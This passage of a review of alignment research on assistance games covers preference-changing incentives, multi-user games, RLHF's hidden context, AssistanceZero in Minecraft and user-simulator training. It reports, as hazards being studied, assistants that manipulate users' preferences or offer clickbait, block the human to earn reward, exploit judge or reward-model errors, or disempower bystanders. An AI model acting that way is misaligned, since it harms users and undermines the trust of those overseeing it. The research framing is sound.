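| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | If he had started as a believer, it would keep him one |
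| Those Bob would have had without the assistant | Leaves him alone | It can't help him improve on them |
| Bob's at each step, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | It can't influence him for the better either |
| Bob's now, ignoring all later steps | Leaves him alone | It can't plan, and may still use influence that pays off immediately |
| Those of a version the designer picks | Depends on the version | Someone must decide which Bob is right |
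| Every possible Bob's, if all prefer the result to inaction | Leaves him alone | It may never be allowed to do anything |

Objectives that allow useful influence also tend to allow harmful influence, while those that reliably prevent harm can leave the assistant doing nothing. Banning all influence would be a poor rule for a tutor or a therapist, whose job is to change people. The numbers in the model can't be used to tell useful influence from harmful influence. The same model would apply if the assistant were giving Bob piano lessons that he dreaded at first and later loved, a change many people would welcome.

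Making an assistant plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which a person's values can change once, irreversibly. If she would be more satisfied on average after the change, an assistant that adds up her satisfaction at each step will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. But an assistant that plans only one step ahead would offer clickbait, which pleases people immediately and later loses their trust.

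Rohin Shah's reply to Armstrong about heroin assumed that the person's preferences, θ, were fixed, but in these examples the assistant changes them. The examples show that the assistant can have an incentive to do this, but not how often real systems act on it, and the comparison with current training methods depends on several simplifications. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without solving this problem.

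### People who want different things

In a *multi-principal assistance game*, one assistant serves several people. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider an assistant that maximizes the sum of these people's rewards, while each person cares only about her own. The game is then not fully cooperative, and a person may gain by misleading the assistant about what she wants.

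In a test with two simulated people on a grid, the assistant used a standard inverse reinforcement learning method to infer a single reward from one route by each person. The second person did best by taking the route she really preferred if the two wanted similar things, but if they wanted very different things, she did better with a misleading route that pulled the inferred reward towards her own.

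A 1973 voting theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits how a designer can combine several people's demonstrations to decide what an assistant does. If the demonstrations themselves matter little compared with what the assistant does afterwards, a rule without randomness can give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if it allows at most two outcomes or lets one person decide.

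Lying becomes less attractive when the demonstrations have real consequences. Suppose each person makes T drinks, and the assistant records the drink each person makes most often as their favourite. It then serves everyone one round of the most common favourite. To change her recorded favourite, Ana has to make something else at least half the time. If her favourite is worth at most C and beats the alternatives by more than ε, she loses more than εT/2 by lying and gains at most C. Honesty is best once T is above 2C/ε, which is 20 drinks if C = 1 and ε = 0.1. But these honest choices reveal only what people like best, and the assistant also needs to know how much they care. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, with several people, regret can keep growing in proportion to time even if nobody lies or makes a mistake.

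### What pooled comparisons measure

RLHF usually combines comparisons from many raters into one reward model, whose input doesn't identify who gave which answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to data with hidden context ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally many comparisons of each pair, and a model that can assign any score to any option.

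Suppose no rater makes mistakes, and 60% prefer coffee to tea and tea to cocoa, while the other 40% prefer tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee.

| | Wins against coffee | Wins against tea | Wins against cocoa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tea | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Cocoa | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks tea first, although most raters prefer coffee to either alternative. If the developers had left out cocoa, coffee would have come first. The coffee drinkers can also make coffee win by falsely claiming to prefer cocoa to tea. If they all do this, tea's average falls to 40%, cocoa's rises to 50%, and coffee comes first with 60%. The reversed ranking in Xing's example of uneven attention has the same cause.

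Whether tea is the wrong choice depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the tea drinkers value tea at 1 and coffee at 0. If the coffee drinkers value coffee at 1 and tea at 0.9, tea is worth 0.94 on average and coffee 0.60. If they value coffee at 10 and tea at 1, coffee is worth 6 on average and tea 1. Raters would give the same comparisons in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. Response times, which Echenique and colleagues use to measure strength of preference, might supply some of the missing information.

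The loss can fall on a minority with a lot at stake. In one of the paper's examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, using raters who mostly come from high-income families. These raters would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Weighting answers by how strongly raters feel would help low-income students, but it would also give more power to people with extreme preferences.

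Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25% of the time. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method can detect hidden disagreement and make a system more cautious about it, but it doesn't settle whose view should prevail.

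### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude from problems like these that preferences are the wrong target. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and they may have no common scale for weighing, say, a friendship against a career. A preference is therefore evidence, sometimes poor, of what matters to someone. The paper proposes that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A good general assistant would leave hard choices to Ana and help her make them well. It would put her lasting values ahead of a passing request and refuse to harm others for her.

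On this view, RLHF already aims partly at such standards, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than say what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept reward learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily weigh quality against cost. But researchers seldom draw these distinctions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most leave values undefined and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. In a research brief, the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich (IEAI, 2026) sees some merit in the practice, because it lets developers attach numbers to options and connect them to abstract norms.

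Supporters of the preference-based approach can reasonably reply that preferences in Russell's broad sense can include norms and other people's welfare. The target could then be Ana's *informed* preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew the facts and had thought them through. This would cover people who are still learning and many who make up their minds on the spot.

For groups, the reply draws on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose every person and the assistant satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the assistant prefers whatever everyone prefers. Then the assistant must act as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of people's utilities. If its negotiated standards can't be written as such a sum, it must violate an axiom or sometimes fail to prefer an option that everyone thinks is better.

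Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the theorem's premises. They doubt that people can rank every pair of outcomes, and they point out that comparing one person's gain with another's requires a moral judgement that utility theory doesn't provide. Informed preferences don't resolve Bob's case either, because people's values can drift, or change by choice, without those people becoming better informed.

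These are good reasons to think preferences aren't enough, but role-based standards have some of the same problems. A rule against manipulation protects Bob only if someone can say which influences count as manipulation. Developers would probably have to learn that from people's judgements of particular cases, and many of those people may never have thought about the question.

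## Assistants trained by solving assistance games

For years, assistance games stayed too small to train a useful assistant. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues) found that earlier studies mostly used small grids with fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. One obstacle is planning under uncertainty, since the exact methods described earlier soon run out of time or memory. Another is that reinforcement learning takes a great many trials, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a person would have to take part in each one. Developers therefore train assistants with simulated humans, but an assistant trained with a poor simulation may be of little use to real people.

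### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Laidlaw and colleagues set their game in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. The human has to build a particular house and sees its plan as a transparent outline. The assistant can't see the plan or exchange messages with the human, so it has to infer the whole plan, θ, from what she builds and removes. The plan assigns one of ten block types (including air) to every position in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The plans used in the game come from houses that people designed for an earlier study, and the researchers kept some for testing.

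At each step, a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If the assistant thinks that a certain block belongs in an empty position with probability p, placing it is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average. It loses 0.4 points at p = 0.3 and gains 0.6 at p = 0.8. Some jobs need little knowledge of the plan, such as digging out the foundation once the human has outlined it. Others, such as adding the final decorations, need a lot.

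### Why the standard algorithm failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried training an assistant for a fixed simulated human with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO has the assistant try out actions, then raises the probability of those that led to more reward than expected. The assistant easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan, but it learned to build almost nothing when the plan was hidden.

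The researchers blame the assistant's poor performance on noise in the reward. The shared total includes points from the human's actions, which the assistant influences only indirectly, and even a sensible guess about the house sometimes loses a point. These effects add up over a game of up to 1,500 steps. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks usually loses points, so the assistant stops doing either. To do better, it would have to learn to predict the plan while also learning to act on its predictions, all from the same noisy reward.

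Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, as did adding a training term that encouraged it to place the right blocks. The researchers warn that the first change could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

### How AssistanceZero works

The AssistanceZero algorithm separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go and chess better than any human. AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves, which requires knowing what each move leads to and what counts as success. In an assistance game, the assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor how much reward an action will earn. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both. From everything that has happened so far, the network produces four outputs:

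- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the total future reward
- a probability for each block type at each position in the plan
- a probability for each action the human might take next.

The predicted plan serves as the assistant's belief about θ. This belief takes only 11,000 numbers, because the network gives separate probabilities for each position. These are enough to calculate the expected reward of placing a block, because that reward depends on only one position. Separate probabilities can't represent the belief that a roof is either all wood or all stone, but the network can revise its predictions for the whole roof after seeing the first block.

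To choose an action, the assistant runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeats these steps many times:

1. Pick an assistant action that has looked valuable so far, or one that the network favours and the search has seldom tried.
2. Draw a human action from the network's predictions.
3. Work out the resulting state, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted plan. The human's action is itself evidence about the plan, so the search updates its prediction before scoring her action.
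4. Continue until the search reaches a situation it hasn't seen, use the network's estimate of future reward there, and update the value of every action along the way.

The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often.

Training alternates between playing games and adjusting the network to reduce a loss with five parts. The first pushes the action probabilities towards the choices of the search, and the second pushes the reward estimate towards the reward that followed. The third and fourth penalize the network for giving a low probability to the true plan and to the human's actual next action. The assistant never sees the plan during play, but the training program selected it and can use it to check the prediction afterwards. The fifth discourages the network from moving far from its earlier predictions about the plan, because the network tended to overfit to the latest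 houses. In a separate test, the assistant built 25% of the house when trained with this part of the loss and 18% when trained without it.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants over 1,000 games with new houses and a simulated human that imitated real players.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
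| PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

With AssistanceZero, the human did 21% less building, and the two together completed more of the house. The trained network did just as well without the search, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during the game.

### Which simulated human to train with

These results depend on the simulated human, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half alone and half with an experienced player as the assistant. Two of the simulated humans were trained by reinforcement learning without these recordings. One of these, trained with PPO, approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three were trained to imitate the recordings, one using the sessions alone, one using the sessions with an assistant, and one using both. The last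 three combined imitation with planning, using a tree search for rewarding actions that were close to what people do.

The table shows the two reward-based models and the two that learned from all 18 sessions. The error measures how badly each model predicted the actions of people building alone.

| Simulated human | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
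| PPO | 12.2 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.9 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 2.0 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-based models predicted people poorly and built far too fast. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small mistakes accumulated and it fell behind. Imitation with planning predicted nearly as well and built at about the speed of real people.

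The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight simulated humans and tested each assistant with all eight. The human models that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants overall, and the reward-based models produced the worst. This is direct evidence that training with a convenient but unrealistic human model can make an assistant worse. However, the test also used simulated humans, and three of them combined imitation with planning, which may have favoured assistants trained with that kind of model.

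### Building with real people

In their main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero, an assistant trained with imitation and planning, against one trained the way language models usually are. The second assistant first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict building actions without seeing the plan, then learned to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recorded sessions. With a simulated partner, it built 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%.

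Sixteen people then built the same house several times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with a human expert. The order was random, and they were not told which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness out of 5.

| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

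The study shows that an assistant trained by solving a large assistance game can help real people with goals it has never seen. It doesn't show that this works better than RLHF, because the researchers didn't include full RLHF among the baselines. They explain that RLHF usually has raters compare single responses, but more than half of an assistant's actions in this game are movements. A rater could hardly say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. The imitation-trained assistant was also a fairly weak baseline, because it learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for it.

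### A plan for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train language models this way. The human's and assistant's messages become their actions, and θ is a written description of a task. One language model plays a person who wants the task done, perhaps after extra training on real conversations. Another is given the description and judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task. An assistant trained over whole conversations has a reason to ask clarifying questions. It also has less reason to fool the user, because the judge has the task description and will give bad work a low score. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge and reward the assistant for fixing bugs the user hasn't noticed.

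In the Minecraft game, a program compared each block with the plan, so the reward was exact. A language model that acts as judge can be wrong, and the assistant will learn to exploit its mistakes, just as models trained with RLHF exploit those of a reward model. Hidden tests catch only the bugs they cover. The simulated user also makes errors, which affect what the assistant learns about people.

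In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar design. The assistant couldn't see the simulated user's goal. Two language models that knew the goal scored each conversation. They trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users. One was an ordinary language model told to play a user, and another had learned to imitate users' messages in a large collection of real conversations. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn.

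| Comparison | Share of choices won |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-player, against the untrained assistant | 51% |
| Trained with the imitator, against the untrained assistant | 58% |
| Trained with the imitator, against trained with the role-player | 57% |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score from the judges from 69 to 89 out of 100 when the role-player was its partner, but made no detectable difference to real people. When the imitator was its partner, the assistant scored only 73, compared with 83 for the one trained with the imitator. Suh and colleagues explain that role-playing models are too cooperative and write tidy, predictable messages, while real users withhold information, phrase things confusingly and get frustrated. Training with a larger imitator helped, but a more capable role-player didn't.

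As in Minecraft, the gain came from data about real behaviour, but it was modest compared with the untrained assistant. People's choices also can't show whether an assistant avoids mistakes that its users would miss. The researchers warn that an assistant can overfit to the biases of its judges, so they used different judges for a separate test on requests from real conversations. The assistant trained with the imitator did best in that test too.

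Other work tries to improve the simulated user. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains one on real conversations and people's own reasons for sending each message. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to keep a simulated user close to its assigned goal without making its messages less natural. Making the simulated user less informative doesn't seem to be enough. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), agents trained with part of the simulated user's replies removed served uninformative users no better than agents trained on full replies.

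### Goals that appear during a conversation

The Minecraft game has a very large but fixed list of goals, and the human's goal never changes. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions. In its *open-universe assistance game*, a changing set of goals written in ordinary language replaces θ. For example, someone may start by asking for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for 12, and later add that it must contain no dairy. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

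Exact solutions are impractical to compute, so GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue) approximates them with a language model. After each exchange, the model proposes new sets of goals and removes unlikely ones. In one version, it also compares the sets two at a time to judge which fits the conversation better, and the share of comparisons a set wins estimates how plausible it is. The assistant acts on plausible sets and can ask about the rest.

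Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. In each area, at least one version of GOOD matched or outperformed assistants that worked from the whole conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. The users were simulated and language models gave the scores, though people ranked the methods similarly in a small check.

In a separate test with 30 multiple-choice questions, the method was better at choosing among candidate goals than at generating them. When the right answer was among the candidates, pairwise comparison always found it, while asking a model directly succeeded 56–63% of the time. When the method had to generate the candidates itself, it was right only 33% of the time, no better than the alternatives. This weakness is a practical version of the dispute between Russell and Yudkowsky about the prior, because an assistant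 can't infer a goal it hasn't considered, however much evidence it has.

Letting goals change also brings back the problem of influence. An assistant that earns a point for each current goal it satisfies could earn more points by steering people towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

### Asking only when it pays

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models without further training. Its method, REVOIR, has a model list several things the user may want and rate how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the possible answers to a question and estimates how much better the assistant could act with them. The assistant asks the question only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking.

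The assistant in Ana's kitchen made the same comparison when it was 73% sure she wanted coffee and decided to ask. REVOIR also covers the case where the user can correct a mistake. If Ana could exchange the wrong drink for the right one at a total loss of 0.2, brewing coffee immediately would have an expected regret of only 0.27 × 0.2, or about 0.05. That is less than the 0.1 penalty for asking, so the assistant should brew the coffee.

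In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR met 56–59% of preferences when it had some example users to learn from, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it met about 50%. In a question-answering test, REVOIR was the only method that asked fewer questions overall when simulated users could correct its answers. Ordinary reasoning models rarely asked for clarification when set to think longer, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to work on the answer instead of checking their interpretation of the question.

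REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues haven't yet tested it with real users. They measured the kinds of error that the plan for language models would have to tolerate. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automated judge on an answer's quality in 41 of 57.

### Help without inferring a reward

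An assistant might avoid many of these problems if it never had to work out what a person wants. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) train an assistant to increase a person's *empowerment*, meaning her influence over what happens. They measure this by the *mutual information* between her current action and later states, which is how much knowing the action helps predict those states.

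Suppose Ana is equally likely to try either of two doors. If the doors open into different rooms, her choice determines where she ends up, which counts as 1 bit. If a box blocks one door and she ends up in the same room either way, her choice counts as 0 bits. An assistant that moves the box gains 1 bit without knowing which room she wants.

Myers and colleagues prove a link between empowerment and reward:

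√(empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (average reward)

Here e is about 2.718, and empowerment is the discounted total over the whole interaction. Raising empowerment therefore raises the minimum average reward. The theorem assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, every state is reachable, the assistant looks far enough ahead, and the possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The average is taken over all those rewards, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a person with one particular goal.

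In a simulated cooking game with three kitchen layouts, the empowering assistant scored 72, 8.4 and 91, compared with 60, 6.0 and 39 for an assistant that inferred the reward. But an assistant that acted at random scored 59, 6.0 and 69, so the reward-inferring assistant was a weak baseline. The study involved no real people.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to programming. When a programmer types something predictable, her typing has little influence on the result. An assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop where she has a decision to make. The researchers train it on the longest continuation of a program to which a language model assigns a probability above a threshold. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5, the running product is 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.46. With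 a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and stop.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained model that could write at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. The programmers accepted 8.1% of the assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, which may explain much of the preference. Ellis and colleagues tested it only on competitive programming problems and didn't compare it with an assistant that infers goals. The method identifies a programmer's decisions as the parts of the code that a language model predicts poorly, so if a programmer wants something unusual at a point where most people write the same thing, the assistant will fill in the usual code.

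Empowerment fails as an objective when people want to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family deciding to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. An assistant that maximized their options might discourage them. It might also keep cake in the house when Ana wants help eating less of it. An assistant that inferred their rewards correctly could help both the family and Ana. Empowerment avoids errors in inferring a reward by giving the assistant a fixed objective, which can be wrong like any other fixed objective.

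An assistant that empowers one person can also disempower others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated grids where an assistant moved boxes to increase one person's influence while a bystander pursued a separate goal. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence in 27–96% of the grids than with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even on the same grids, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. In an office, a scheduling assistant might keep reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving colleagues with nowhere to meet. Inferring the manager's reward wouldn't by itself protect the colleagues, because an assistant that serves only the manager will consider them only as much as the manager does.
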